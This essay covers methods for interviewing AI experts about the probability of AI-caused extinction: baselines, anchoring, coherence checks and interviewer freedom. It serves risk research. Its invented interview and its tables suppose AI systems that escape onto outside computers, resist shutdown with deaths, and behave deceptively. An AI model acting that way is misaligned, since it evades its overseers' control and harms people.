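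The clinicians did put the patients in almost the same order on both scales, and they called about a third of the cases dangerous with either one. Slovic and Monahan concluded that the numbers were meaningful relative to one another but not in absolute terms. This is encouraging for interviewers who want to know which of an expert's signals matters most, but less so for update factors, which are ratios and so can change with the scale. The clinicians' average probability for the most dangerous patient was about four times that for the least dangerous one on the ordinary scale, and about 13 times on the scale with small probabilities. If AI experts behave similarly, a signal could have a much larger update factor in one format than in another, even if the expert's opinion of it is the same. Interviewers should therefore use the same format throughout an interview and across all the interviews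 they want to compare.

Unlike AI experts, the clinicians had no settled view of the cases, because they had never seen these patients before. A researcher who has been saying "10%" for years will probably say 10% in any format. That would make the baseline stable but not necessarily accurate, since the habit of discussing the risk in percentages may have shaped the number.

The direct test would be to ask AI experts and superforecasters about extinction in both formats. In September 2024, Karger said that FRI had not yet done this. In November 2025, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* cited the factor of 750,000 as proof that wording can greatly bias a survey. One of the panel report's authors replied that this confused a problem in measuring low probabilities with the broader effects of question wording. The author added that the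 panel was testing how much framing affected its answers and would publish more later.

The distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't help an interviewer much. Experts disagree about whether extinction caused by AI is very unlikely. People who answered 2% in the public survey gave no sign that they would later say 1 in 30 million. An interviewer can't tell from the first answer whether an expert means 2% or only "unlikely".

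The difference matters because someone who starts with a very low probability must think they are unlikely to learn anything that would raise it much. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the probability of extinction at one in a million. This person must believe there is at most a one in a thousand chance of ever learning something that would raise it to 0.1%. If the person really means 2%, many likely events may change their mind.

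Researchers may find better ways of asking about small probabilities by testing them on questions with known answers. For example, they can ask people how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting and compare the answers with official statistics. Karger described an experiment of this kind, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking produced more accurate answers than others. Only a few hundred people had taken part by then, and Karger didn't know whether the result would hold up.

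### The baseline as an anchor

*Anchoring* is people's tendency to shift their next estimate towards a number they have just seen or heard. In a tree interview, the most prominent number is the expert's own baseline. It stays on the shared screen, and the interviewer repeats it, as scripted, just before asking for the probability after a warning signal.

Anchoring on the starting probability can make a signal look less informative than it is. Suppose an expert starts at 2% and, without a reminder of that figure, would say 12% after a certain event. The update factor would be 6. If seeing the 2% on the screen lowers the answer to 7%, the factor drops to 3.5. A high baseline can raise answers in the same way. An expert who starts at 40% might say 25% after good news, but would have said 10% without seeing the baseline.

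The way the interviewer asks for signals pushes in the other direction. An expert who has just spent ten minutes looking for the event that would most increase the risk may feel obliged to raise the number noticeably. Many people also prefer round percentages, so an expert who starts at 1% may go straight to 2% or 5% because 1.2% seems too precise. The FRI interviews can't show which of these effects was stronger, since the standard procedure was to draw the baseline on the diagram.

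The reminder is there for a reason, though. An expert who has forgotten the baseline may give an updated probability that is lower than the baseline when it should be higher, and McCaslin and colleagues found it helpful to show people their tree as it grew. As a compromise, the interviewer could hide the baseline until the expert has given the first updated probability, then show both numbers and ask whether the change looks right. With enough interviews, a researcher could hide the baseline from a random half of the experts and compare the update factors between the two groups.

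Other anchors are easier to avoid. The FRI guide warns against explaining the method with an example tree on a similar subject, because the example could prime the expert. For the same reason, interviewers shouldn't mention what other experts have said, or encourage a reluctant expert by asking whether the number is "more like 1% or 10%".

### Ways to get a better baseline

In the FRI script, the interviewer asks for the baseline once, aloud. The simplest improvement is to ask for it in writing a few days earlier, perhaps in the same email that asks when the expert expects transformative AI. The expert then has time to think and can't be influenced by the interviewer's reaction. But experts may look up other estimates before they reply, and nobody is there to notice if their number rests on an unstated assumption such as "if we do nothing", so the interviewer should begin the call by checking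 what the number assumes. Asking in writing doesn't prevent anchoring and may make it worse, because people may feel more committed to a number they have sent to someone.

Asking for a range first can help an expert who is reluctant to name a figure. A commenter on *Input sought on next steps for the XPT* (Morris, 2023) suggested starting with the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrowing it. This would quickly distinguish an expert who means 2% from one who means one in a million. But the clinicians' answers changed with the options on the scale, so a list of ranges could also steer the expert. It is safer to let experts name their own upper and lower limits, and then to ask for a single best estimate within them.

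The most direct way to check for the problem in the public survey is to ask for the probability in two formats. The interviewer could ask for a percentage in the email and, at the start of the call, ask how many of 100,000 similar situations the expert would expect to end in extinction. Converting the first answer and reading it back is quicker, but people may agree to the converted figure out of politeness. A fixed denominator such as 100,000 is also easier to work with than "1 in X". *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think 1 in 700 is the larger risk because 700 is the larger number. An expert comparing probabilities before and after an event could make the same mistake.

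If the two answers conflict, the interviewer should show the expert both, ask which is closer to what they believe, and record both. The interviewer should not average them, because the result would depend mostly on the choice of average. The ordinary average of 2% and 1 in 30 million is 1%, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 39,000. Some experts will find they have no stable number. Their signals may still be useful, but their update factors should stay out of any group average.

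Asking for the baseline again at the end takes a few seconds. A different answer may mean that the first one was careless, or that working through the scenarios changed how likely the expert thinks extinction is. The interviewer should keep the original figure and record the new one next to it, because the expert gave the update factors with the first number in mind. If the baseline has been on the screen for an hour, an unchanged answer is only weak evidence that the expert's estimate is stable.

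For most projects, a written baseline, a quick check for hidden conditions and a second request for the probability at the end would be worth two or three extra minutes on the call. Asking the question in a second format is most useful when an expert's first answer is below about 5%, because a careless "1%" could stand for almost any smaller number. When an expert says 40%, it is much more important to find out whether the figure assumes that nobody will do anything about the risk.

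## Building the path of warning signals

Once the baseline probability is on the diagram, the interviewer has about 45 minutes to find events that would change it. McCaslin and colleagues describe how they divided the hour, but the script they published for other interviewers has slightly different targets.

| Stage | Minutes in the FRI interviews | Minutes in the published script |
|---|---|---|
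| Introduction | 5 | 5 |
| Baseline, dates and driving forces | 5–10 | 5 |
| First node | 15–20 | 15 |
| Second node | 10–15 | 15 |
| Third node | 10–15 | 15 |
| Closing questions | 5 | 5 |

For every node, the expert brainstorms, chooses an event, describes it in more detail and gives probabilities, and the interviewer adds the result to the diagram. The FRI interviewers allowed the most time for the first node but still often ran out of time for planned parts of the interview.

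### Choosing a signal

As a warm-up, the interviewer asks what main forces will raise or lower the risk over the next few decades. An expert might mention competition between AI companies, or how quickly researchers learn to control their systems. The answer outlines the expert's thinking, which makes later ideas easier to follow, and gives the interviewer prompts to use if the expert gets stuck. A warning signal has to be something that either happens by a given date or doesn't, such as two leading companies abandoning their safety tests by 2030. A force like competition doesn't qualify, because it will continue to some extent in any case.

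The interviewer then asks which events by the first date would most increase the expert's probability of extinction, and lets the expert brainstorm for five to ten minutes. The interviewer reads the list back and asks which idea is best. If the expert can't decide, McCaslin and colleagues suggest explaining that "best" means most informative about the outcome. They also suggest asking for quick estimates of how likely each event is and what the risk would be if it happened, then comparing the answers with a calculator or by feel.

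An interviewer can roughly compare events by multiplying each one's probability by the number of percentage points it would add to the risk. Suppose the baseline risk is 10%. An event with a 30% chance of happening that would raise the risk to 25% scores 0.3 × 15, or 4.5. An event with a 10% chance that would raise it to 50% scores 4, and one with a 60% chance that would raise it to 12% scores 1.2. The interviewer can drop the third event, but the first two scores are close enough that the expert should choose between those events. The score can leave out the case where the event doesn't happen, because the fall in risk, weighted by its probability, always equals the weighted rise.

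Experts may also join ideas with AND or OR, as long as the result is still a yes/no question. AND suits signs that would be alarming only together. One interviewee's question required both that an extinction-level virus be physically possible and that small groups have the technology to make it. OR suits different events that would be about equally alarming, such as someone using AI to break into a weapons system or to design a pandemic virus. Interviewees seem to have preferred AND, which they used in eight of the ten alignment questions that combined different themes.

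Whether events are joined with AND or OR greatly affects how likely the signal is. If two independent events each have a 30% chance, the chance of both is 9% and the chance of at least one is 51%. Joining events with AND lowers the probability less when they tend to occur together. If the second event has an 80% chance once the first has happened, the chance of both is 24%.

Some signals are too close to the outcome to be useful. The essay *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* rules out any signal whose definition overlaps with the ultimate question. An AI killing 99% of humanity by 2070 falls just short of FRI's definition of extinction, but it is too close to extinction to serve as an early warning.

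After choosing an event, the expert adds detail, such as concrete examples or ways to measure it. The question writers will settle the exact wording later, so the description only needs to be clear enough that the expert has the same event in mind when judging how likely it is and what it would mean.

In the script, the interviewer then asks for the signal's probability, repeats the expert's current probability of extinction, and asks what that probability would be if the signal occurred. For the later nodes, McCaslin and colleagues tell the interviewer to repeat these steps. An interviewer who took this literally would keep repeating the original baseline. At the second node, the right number to repeat is the probability of extinction the expert gave on the assumption that the first signal occurred, because the expert is now supposed to imagine a world in which it has.

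An AI model might be able to do some of the brainstorming. The essay on conditional forecasting describes a 2023 conference session in which half the participants wrote intermediate questions. The other half judged these alongside questions from a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, without knowing which were which. The judges found the model's questions more informative on average, but the session was very small.

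Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, *CruxBench*. They asked eight models to propose events that would change the odds on 293 prediction-market questions, then measured how far the market moved when each event was settled. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored about twice as high as a randomly chosen moment, but only an eighth as high as the best moment chosen with hindsight. More capable models scored higher, so newer ones may do better. However, the events had to be settled within 30 days, and nobody knows whether the results apply to events decades away. For now, a model's list is probably most useful for helping the interviewer prepare.

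### At least 10% likely

The FRI interviewers told experts that a signal had to be one they considered at least 10% likely. This rule keeps the discussion away from events that would greatly change anyone's view of the risk but will almost certainly never happen.

After the first node, the 10% could be a conditional probability, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. An event might be very unlikely today but reasonably likely if the earlier signals have occurred. The rule therefore allows very unlikely paths. If each of three signals has a 10% chance given the ones before it, the chance that all three occur is one in a thousand.

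McCaslin and colleagues had two doubts about the threshold. Experts who hear "at least 10%" may anchor on it and look for events that barely qualify, even though there may be better signals among more likely events. Experts may also give higher probabilities than other forecasters to harmful events in their own field, so an event that an expert considers 10% likely may seem far-fetched to the people who later forecast it.

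The later ratings partly support the second doubt. Experts and superforecasters both rated six of the 2030 questions from the interviews, and the experts' average probability was about 40%, compared with 32% for the superforecasters. But the experts' estimates were higher for only three of the six:

| Event by 2030 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A leading company's AI behaves deceptively | 66% | 32% |
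| AI buys goods and services autonomously on a large scale | 54% | 35% |
| AI shuts many people out of assets, voting, travel or jobs | 37% | 16% |
| An AI arms race with no clear leader | 38% | 39% |
| Experts consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and cheap | 25% | 39% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 17% | 33% |

Only four or five experts rated each question, so adding a few more could easily change these averages. Still, the pattern fits the researchers' suspicion, since two of the three events that experts considered more likely were AI systems deceiving or harming people.

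Raising the threshold makes sense if the goal is to write questions for other forecasters, because they learn little from a question they are already sure will resolve "no". It makes less sense if the goal is to learn what would change the expert's own mind. McCaslin and colleagues themselves questioned whether superforecasters should set the standard. To avoid anchoring the expert, the interviewer can ask for events that are "reasonably likely" without giving a number, then ask for each event's probability and set aside anything below 10%.

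The rule has no upper limit, although very likely events also make poor signals when they are bad news. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) did set an upper limit. Each expert would have had to make 50 estimates for a single model of ransomware attacks, so the study left out factors whose baseline probability was at least 85%. In a tree interview, the expert can instead use the opposite of a very likely event as the signal. If someone is 90% sure that companies will still be able to switch off their systems in 2050, the useful signal is that they won't be able to, which has a 10% chance.

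### How far one signal can raise the risk

A signal's probability limits how much it can raise the risk. The limit follows from the rule used in the influenza example, that the baseline is the weighted average of the two branches:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not c) × P(U|not c)

The second term can't be negative, so the first term can't be larger than the total:

P(c) × P(U|c) ≤ P(U)

Dividing both sides by P(c) × P(U) gives a limit on the update factor:

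P(U|c) / P(U) ≤ 1 / P(c)

A signal with a 10% chance of occurring can therefore multiply the risk of extinction by at most 10, and one with a 50% chance can at most double it. An expert who considers an event likely has already included most of its consequences in the baseline estimate. A signal reaches these limits only if extinction is impossible without it.

The baseline also limits the update factor. An expert who starts at 40% can't have a factor above 2.5, however unlikely the signal is.

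Good news can likewise lower an estimate only so far. Suppose an expert starts at 90% and names a reassuring event with a 50% chance of happening. The risk with the event and the risk without it must average 90%. Since the risk without it can't exceed 100%, the risk with it can't be below 80%. If the expert says the event would bring the risk down to 30%, at least one of the three numbers must be wrong.

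Even practiced forecasters often make such mistakes. When FRI later surveyed superforecasters, it checked whether P(c) × P(U|c) was below the baseline and asked them to revise their answers if it wasn't. McCaslin and colleagues report that forecasters often struggled at first to give coherent answers. One interviewee gave incoherent probabilities for three nodes, which the researchers left out of their averages.

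An interviewer who notices that an expert's forecasts are inconsistent should explain the problem in percentage points. Suppose the expert's baseline risk of catastrophe is 10%, but they give an event a 50% chance of happening and a 25% risk of catastrophe if it does. That branch alone contributes 12.5 points, more than the whole baseline. The expert may have pictured a mild version of the event when judging how likely it was and a severe version when judging what it would mean. In that case, describing the event more precisely may solve the problem without changing the baseline.

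### What is lost without the signal's probability

The FRI interviewers asked what the risk would be if a signal occurred, but not how likely the signal was. McCaslin and colleagues regretted this and added the question to their script. The question takes only a few seconds, and without it an interviewer can't apply the coherence rule or tell what it would mean if the signal never occurred.

Suppose an expert starts at 10% and says that a certain event would raise the risk to 25%. The risk without the event depends entirely on how likely the event is:

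| Probability of the event | Risk if it doesn't happen |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8.3% |
| 20% | 6.3% |
| 30% | 3.6% |
| 40% | 0% |
| 50% | Impossible |

If the event has a 10% chance of happening, reaching 2030 without it should lower the expert's estimate of extinction risk only slightly. If it has a 30% chance, the estimate should fall by almost two thirds. At 40%, the expert's answers imply that humanity is completely safe unless the event happens, and at 50% they contradict each other. An interviewer who records only "10%, then 25%" can't tell which of these cases applies.

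The update factor alone is also not enough to rank signals because, as Dai and colleagues point out, ratio-based measures ignore how likely an event is. A signal that would triple the estimated risk but has a 1% chance of occurring would rank above one that would double it and has a 40% chance, even though the second is much more likely to change anyone's mind.

The later surveys couldn't fully replace the missing answers, because they recorded other people's views on the reworded questions, not how likely the interviewees had considered their own signals. An interviewer who forgets to ask how likely a signal is can email the question the same day.

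When there is time, it is better to also ask the expert directly what the risk would be if the signal didn't occur. The answers may imply a different baseline from the one the expert gave, which can be a sign that thinking about the event has changed the expert's view. The interviewer would miss this mismatch by calculating the number and only asking the expert to agree with it. The calculation is still useful as a check afterwards.

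### A path with three nodes

The following interview is invented. Lena, an AI researcher, gives a baseline probability of 10% and mentions society's growing dependence on AI as a driving force.

For 2030, she chooses the event that an AI system copies itself onto outside computers and its developer needs more than a month to shut down every copy. She gives this a 30% chance and says it would raise her probability of extinction to 25%. It therefore contributes 7.5 percentage points to her overall 10% probability of extinction. The remaining 2.5 points come from the other 70% of cases, so her probability of extinction in those cases is 2.5/70, or about 3.6%.

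The interviewer asks her to imagine that it is 2030, the escape has happened and her probability is 25%. As her signal for 2050, she chooses a major government admitting that it can't safely switch off the AI systems running its power grid. Given the escape, she considers this 25% likely and says it would raise her probability to 50%. Without it, her probability would fall to 16.7%, because 25% × 50% + 75% × 16.7% = 25%.

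The interviewer has to make clear that the question is about a world in which the escape has happened. If Lena thinks there is only a 5% chance of such an admission without an escape, its overall probability is 30% × 25% + 70% × 5%, or 11%. If she gave 11% instead of 25% by mistake, the path would seem less than half as likely as she believes.

For 2070, assuming both signals have occurred, she chooses AI systems resisting an attempt to shut them down, with at least a million deaths. She considers this 40% likely and says her probability would be 80% if it happened and 30% if it didn't.

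The three nodes divide the future into four cases:

| What happens | Probability | Risk of extinction | Contribution to the 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No escape | 70% | 3.6% | 2.5 points |
| Escape, but no admission | 22.5% | 16.7% | 3.75 points |
| Escape and admission, but no deadly resistance | 4.5% | 30% | 1.35 points |
| All three signals | 3% | 80% | 2.4 points |

The diagram shows Lena's probability of extinction rising from 10% to 25%, then 50%, then 80%. She gives the full path only a 3% chance, and it accounts for 2.4 of her 10 percentage points, though a reader could easily mistake it for the way she expects extinction to happen. About three quarters of her risk comes from futures in which at least one of the signals doesn't occur. The largest share comes from futures in which an AI escapes but no government makes the admission, and the interviewer hasn't asked how extinction would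 happen in those futures.

The superforecasters who filled in FRI's complete tree gave similar answers. In a simplified version with two of the four signals, they gave a 2.82% chance that extinction-level pathogens would become feasible and that AI would kill over a million people without an effective response. If both happened, their average probability of extinction would rise from 0.94% to 6.21%. This path therefore accounts for about 0.18 percentage points (2.82% × 6.21%) of their 0.94% total, or less than a fifth.

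With a probability on every branch, Lena's path looks like an *event tree*, a diagram that engineers use to trace an initial failure through its possible consequences. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use sequences like this to estimate the harm AI could do. They first choose several scenarios to represent the range of ways the harm could occur, then ask experts for the probability of each step. Lena has described only one scenario, which she chose because it would alarm her. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes increasingly sophisticated scenarios but limited methods for estimating the missing probabilities.

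### What the interviewees proposed

The real paths were more varied than Lena's. One interviewee's signal for 2030 was "QAnon-like US President elected", meaning someone with much more extreme conspiracy beliefs than Donald Trump. The signals for 2050 and 2070 were "A biological agent is created that can cause extinction" and "Biological warfare with extremely risky agent". None of the three mentions AI, although the ultimate question was about extinction caused by AI. The interviewee may have assumed that AI would help create the agent, and the question writers later made this a condition of the third signal.

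Another interviewee's path began with AI shutting many people out of some important part of life, followed by AI systems causing deaths that governments failed to respond to properly. The signal for 2070 was "Aligned AGI does not exist", which is bad news in a world where powerful AI has already killed people. But when superforecasters later rated it as a separate question, it lowered their probability of extinction by about a fifth on average. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the forecasters may have taken it to mean that no AGI of any kind would exist. A signal from late in a path can lose its meaning when it is separated from the earlier steps, so the interviewer's notes should record what the expert was assuming.

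Most signals were set in FRI's default years. Of the 29 signals for the first node, 24 were for 2030 or 2032 and the other five were for 2026 or 2027. Half of the 26 signals for the second node were for 2050, and 10 of the 18 for the third were for 2070. There were more first-node signals than interviews because interviewees sometimes gave more than one signal for the same date.

On average, a signal multiplied an interviewee's probability of extinction by 1.89, and the middle half of the update factors ranged from 1.3 to 2. These factors are modest compared with the maximum of 10 for a signal with a 10% chance of occurring. One reason is that many interviewees started with a high probability, which left less room for an increase.

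The average is hard to interpret without knowing how likely the signals were. For someone who starts at 10%, a signal with a factor of 1.89 raises the risk to 18.9%. If the signal has a 10% chance of appearing, its absence lowers the risk only to 9%, but if it has a 50% chance, its absence lowers the risk to about 1%.

The later factors are also ambiguous, because McCaslin and colleagues divided each conditional probability by the "starting" probability, which could mean the original baseline or the probability just before that node. Lena's factors would average 5.2 relative to the baseline (2.5, 5 and 8) but 2.0 relative to the previous node (2.5, 2 and 1.6). She would be an extreme case by the first method and close to typical by the second. Anyone publishing results from such interviews should give both figures.

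When experts later rated a selection of the questions, along with two from public forecasting sites, the average factor was 1.2 for 2030 and 1.8 for later dates. People unsurprisingly respond more strongly to signals they chose themselves, since they chose signals that would affect them strongly. The raters also saw each event as a separate question, with different wording and without assuming that earlier signals had occurred.

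### Two nodes or three

Eighteen of the 24 FRI interviews produced signals for a third date. McCaslin and colleagues estimate that leaving out the third node would save 10 to 15 minutes, or allow about 20 minutes for each of the other two. They weren't sure this was worthwhile, because adding a node takes little extra effort once an interview is under way.

The main argument for a third signal is that it takes the expert closer to the outcome. Several experts told the interviewers that moving through successive dates made them think in new ways. A third signal may also show what an expert really fears, which might not be obvious from a modest event in 2030. Experts later rated the questions for 2050 to 2070 as more informative than those for 2030, although the later questions included second signals as well as third ones.

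However, people today have little use for a signal that won't be settled until 2070. Lena's answers about her third signal will also probably never apply, because she gives only a 7.5% chance that the first two will both occur. She also has to keep those two imaginary events in mind while estimating the probability of the third.

Two nodes would be a better default for most projects. The interviewer could use the time saved to ask for the missing probabilities and for a second signal at the first date. For the second signal, the interviewer could ask Lena to suppose that it is 2030 and no AI has escaped, and then ask what else would worry her. Her answer would cover a future she considers 70% likely, while her third node covers one she considers 7.5% likely. A third node is worth including if the project is mainly about how experts imagine the catastrophe itself, or if an expert expects all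 three dates to fall within the next ten or fifteen years.

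## How much freedom to give the interviewer

Tegan McCaslin led 11 of the FRI interviews, Josh Rosenberg led ten and Ezra Karger led the other three. They followed the same outline but made many of their own decisions, such as whether to ask warm-up questions, which dates to suggest when the preset ones failed with an expert, and how to prompt an expert who had run out of ideas. They also decided how much detail to ask for, when to stop brainstorming, and whether to ask for signals of lower risk instead. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the closing questions varied a lot.

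The interviewer's understanding of the expert could shape a signal twice, first during the call and again when the team wrote the forecasting questions. One team member drafted several versions of each question from the interview notes, the others commented, and the interviewer had the final say. Suppose an expert says a "serious AI accident" would be alarming. An interviewer who assumes this means deaths asks how many people would die, writes down the answer, and later approves a question about an accident that kills 1,000 people. Another interviewer might have asked what sort of accident the expert meant, and learned that it was a week without electronic payments.

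Giving the interviewer the last word on a question makes sense because nobody else on the team heard the expert explain the idea. But an interviewer who misunderstood the expert will probably approve a question that repeats the mistake. Emailing the finished question to the expert and asking whether it describes the event they had in mind would catch many of these mistakes.

### Separating the interviewer from the expert

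If one interviewer's experts mostly named signals about alignment and another's mostly named deaths and accidents, the interviewers may have asked different follow-up questions or talked to different kinds of people. In the FRI study, each expert had one interview with one interviewer, so the results can't show which explanation is right. The researchers also changed how they set the dates partway through, so an interviewer who did more of the early interviews could get different results for that reason alone. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) has the same problem with an AI interviewer. A different version of the model interviewed each group of participants at a different time, so nobody can tell which of these differences affected the answers.

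Randomly assigning experts to interviewers would make the groups similar on average, but it needs more experts than most such projects can recruit. If two interviewers each had 12 experts, their average results would have to differ by more than one standard deviation for the difference to show up reliably. That is about the gap between a typical expert and one in the top sixth.

Repeat interviews are more efficient because the expert stays the same. A second interviewer could build a new tree with the same expert a few weeks later. Some experts would have to see the same interviewer twice, to show how much answers change even when the interviewer doesn't. The experts would remember their first tree, and many wouldn't give up another hour. But even five repeat interviews would show whether the choice of interviewer makes an obvious difference.

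A third method, independent second coding, tests how the interviewer understood the answers, but not how the interviewer influenced them. Someone who wasn't on the call listens to the recording, writes down the signal, and compares it with the interviewer's version. Some disagreement is normal even on simple tasks. In *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026), two people rated how specific nearly 400 interview answers were on a five-point scale. Their ratings matched 53% of the time and were within one point 94% of the time.

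In Field and colleagues' interviews on automating AI research, the first author both interviewed the participants and identified the themes in their answers. The researchers used an AI model, Claude, to sort some answers into categories, one transcript at a time, with "unsure" as an option. This provided a second reading of the transcripts, but they covered only what the interviewer had chosen to ask about. Participants could also review their quotations before publication, which protects against misquotation but not against a missed follow-up question.

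Transcripts can reveal some of the interviewer's influence. *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026) found that computer models that analyzed only the interviewer's side of recorded clinical interviews often classified participants as well as models that analyzed only the participants' side, and sometimes better. Software that summarizes a whole transcript could similarly attribute an interviewer's theme to the expert. Researchers can check for this by searching each transcript for the theme of the chosen signal and seeing who mentioned it first. FRI recorded most of its interviews, so its researchers could still do this.

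### The arguments for latitude and for a script

Interviewers need some freedom because they can't predict what experts will say. No script could have included a follow-up question about the "QAnon-like" president that one interviewee proposed. Experts also misunderstand questions in different ways, and an interviewer who is only allowed to repeat the question can't clear up the misunderstanding.

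A fixed script makes interviews easier to compare and gives interviewers fewer chances to suggest answers. It also ensures that they ask the necessary questions. Without a script, an interviewer who spends ten extra minutes on an interesting idea may never ask how likely the expert thinks it is.

Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, express this trade-off as a formula for an AI interviewer:

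value of the interview = α × planned topics covered + γ × relevant new topics found − β × length

The researchers running a study choose the weights α, β and γ, and a tree interview arguably needs different weights at different stages. The purpose of brainstorming is to produce new ideas, so γ should be high during that stage. When the interviewer asks for probabilities, covering the planned questions matters most, because every expert has to answer the same questions on the same assumptions.

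### Experiments with freer interviewing

Survey researchers have tested a narrower kind of freedom. In a *standardized* interview, the interviewer reads each question exactly as written. If the respondent is confused, the interviewer may only repeat the question or probe neutrally. A *conversational* interviewer also reads the question as written but may then explain what it means.

In the 1990s, Conrad and Schober compared the two in a laboratory experiment (*How Interviewers' Conversational Flexibility Affects the Accuracy of Survey Data*). Twenty-two interviewers from the US Census Bureau conducted 43 telephone interviews, using 12 questions from government surveys about jobs, housing and purchases. The respondents answered about fictional people and homes, so the researchers knew the correct answers. Half the cases were straightforward and half were complicated. For example, a room with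 a toilet and a sink is clearly a half bathroom, but a room with only one of them is not, according to the official definition.

| | Standardized | Conversational |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, straightforward cases | 97% | 98% |
| Correct answers, complicated cases | 28% | 87% |
| Median length of interview | 3.4 minutes | 11.5 minutes |

Defenders of standardized interviews worry that interviewers who explain questions will mislead people. The conversational interviewers gave explicit guidance in two thirds of cases, and about 7% of those cases included some wrong guidance. Respondents answered wrongly in fewer than half of these. The interviewers also had to volunteer much of their help. In the complicated cases, respondents asked for help 39% of the time, and interviewers offered it unasked another 51%.

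The same two researchers then tried the technique on people answering about their own lives. In *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey* (Conrad and Schober, 2000), 227 people answered the same ten questions twice, about a week apart, with a different interviewer each time. The first interview was always standardized, and the second was randomly assigned to be standardized or conversational. People changed 11% of their answers in a second standardized interview and 22% in a conversational one. The extra changes seem to have made the answers more accurate, since the purchases people reported fitted the official definitions 95% of the time in conversational interviews and 57% of the time in standardized ones.

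In conversational interviewing, interviewers explain questions in their own words, so the answers might depend more on who asks. *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) tested this in a national face-to-face survey. Conversational interviewing improved the answers. It did not often increase the differences between interviewers, and the increases were too small to cancel the benefit.

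### Do the results apply to probabilities?

Most of these experiments used factual questions, but a probability of extinction is a judgment. The closest test is *The Benefits of Conversational Interviewing Are Independent of Who Asks the Questions* (Hubbard, Conrad and Antoun, 2020), which repeated five factual and five opinion questions at the end of a telephone survey of 490 people. One opinion question called for a rough forecast of whether the country would have good or bad times financially over the next 12 months. A random half of the respondents had a conversational interviewer for the repeated questions.

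| Answers changed the second time | Standardized | Conversational |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Opinion questions | 19.7% | 27.8% |

Hubbard and colleagues conclude that clarification helps with opinions as much as with facts. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than in the laboratory, because nobody knows the correct answer to an opinion question. A changed answer may mean that the respondent understands the question better, or only that the interviewer's explanation steered them.

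The opinion answers changed most when interviewers explained the labels on the answer scale. For these questions, people changed 40% of their answers in conversational interviews and 23% in standardized ones. When interviewers explained the wording of the question, the figures were 20% and 17%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one case, interviewers explained that driving while drowsy is "extremely risky" only if it causes an accident every time, a much stricter standard than most people would apply. The pattern persisted without this question, but the example shows how an explanation can push people towards a different answer. An interviewer who tells an expert what a "2% risk" feels like could do the same.

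The laboratory results probably do apply to the parts of a probability question that have a correct interpretation. Experts need to know what counts as extinction, whether to give an all-things-considered answer, and which earlier signals to assume. An expert who expects AI to leave 50,000 survivors may wonder whether that counts as extinction, just as someone might wonder whether a room with only a sink counts as a half bathroom. The FRI guide recommends having a short definition ready for anyone who asks. The laboratory results suggest also offering it to experts who seem to need it but haven't asked.

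Nobody knows the true risk, so researchers can't check whether an expert's probabilities are correct, but they could check whether they are coherent. An expert whose probabilities break the coherence rule must have misunderstood something or made a mistake. To test understanding, a project could let half its interviewers explain the probability questions freely, have the other half only repeat them, and compare how often the experts' answers are incoherent.

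The survey experiments also don't justify all the freedom the FRI interviewers had. In those experiments, the conversational interviewers explained fixed questions, using official definitions they had studied beforehand. They didn't choose which topics to pursue or when to move on, so the reassuring finding about differences between interviewers doesn't cover those decisions. A sensible policy for tree interviews is to script every request for a probability, let interviewers explain the question but not comment on the answer, and leave the brainstorming open.

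### Asking, listening and taking notes

The FRI guide gives interviewers several rules of conduct. The wordings in the table are invented to illustrate them.

| Rule | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Don't lead the expert | "How would you describe that situation?" | "Would you call that a loss of control?" |
| Leave silences | "Take your time." | "Maybe something like a cyberattack?" |
| Read back the expert's own words | "You said a company 'quietly drops its tests'. Is that the event?" | "So, a collapse of safety culture." |
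| Take examples from another subject | "Heavy snow in January makes a spring flood more likely." | "An AI might copy itself onto other computers." |
| Write up notes within the hour | "'Quietly' = outsiders don't find out. Includes unreleased models." | "Companies less careful." |

A leading question introduces something the expert hasn't mentioned. This is especially harmful in a tree interview, because a polite expert may accept the interviewer's idea and give it a probability, and the finished diagram will look as if the idea was the expert's own. *Conversations at Scale* (Geiecke and Jaravel, 2025) forbids its AI interviewer to suggest even a broad theme. If someone can't answer, it tells the interviewer to ask again from a different angle before moving on. Reminding the expert of the driving forces they named earlier is safe, because it introduces no new idea.

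Silence is harder to judge because its meaning depends on the question. An expert who is silent after an open question about the future is probably thinking, and the FRI guide advises interviewers not to interrupt. But after a question with a precise meaning, a pause can be a sign of confusion. Hubbard and colleagues cite research in which pauses and fillers such as "um" were the best clues that a survey respondent needed clarification. An interviewer who suspects confusion can wait briefly, then ask, "How are you reading the question?"

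Explaining too early is also inefficient. Hubbard and colleagues tested how well 16 of their interviewers could judge a speaker's situation from tone of voice alone. In 16% of questions, low scorers defined terms before the respondent could react, compared with 1% for high scorers. The low scorers' early definitions changed the answer 24% of the time, compared with 35% for definitions they gave after a sign of difficulty. The high scorers also finished sooner, and their respondents changed about as many answers.

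Reading an idea back lets the expert correct it, but only if the interviewer keeps the expert's words. If the expert says "a company quietly drops its tests" and the interviewer reads back "a collapse of safety culture", the expert may accept the more impressive phrase without noticing that it describes a different event. The guide suggests preparing a notes document with space for phrases to read back and reminders of the target times.

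Interviewers should keep the hour after an interview free to add details they had no time to write down. Automatic transcription makes this less urgent than it was in 2022, but a transcript doesn't record which node the expert was pointing at or whether they seemed to be joking. The notes also help the people who write the forecasting questions, most of whom weren't on the call.

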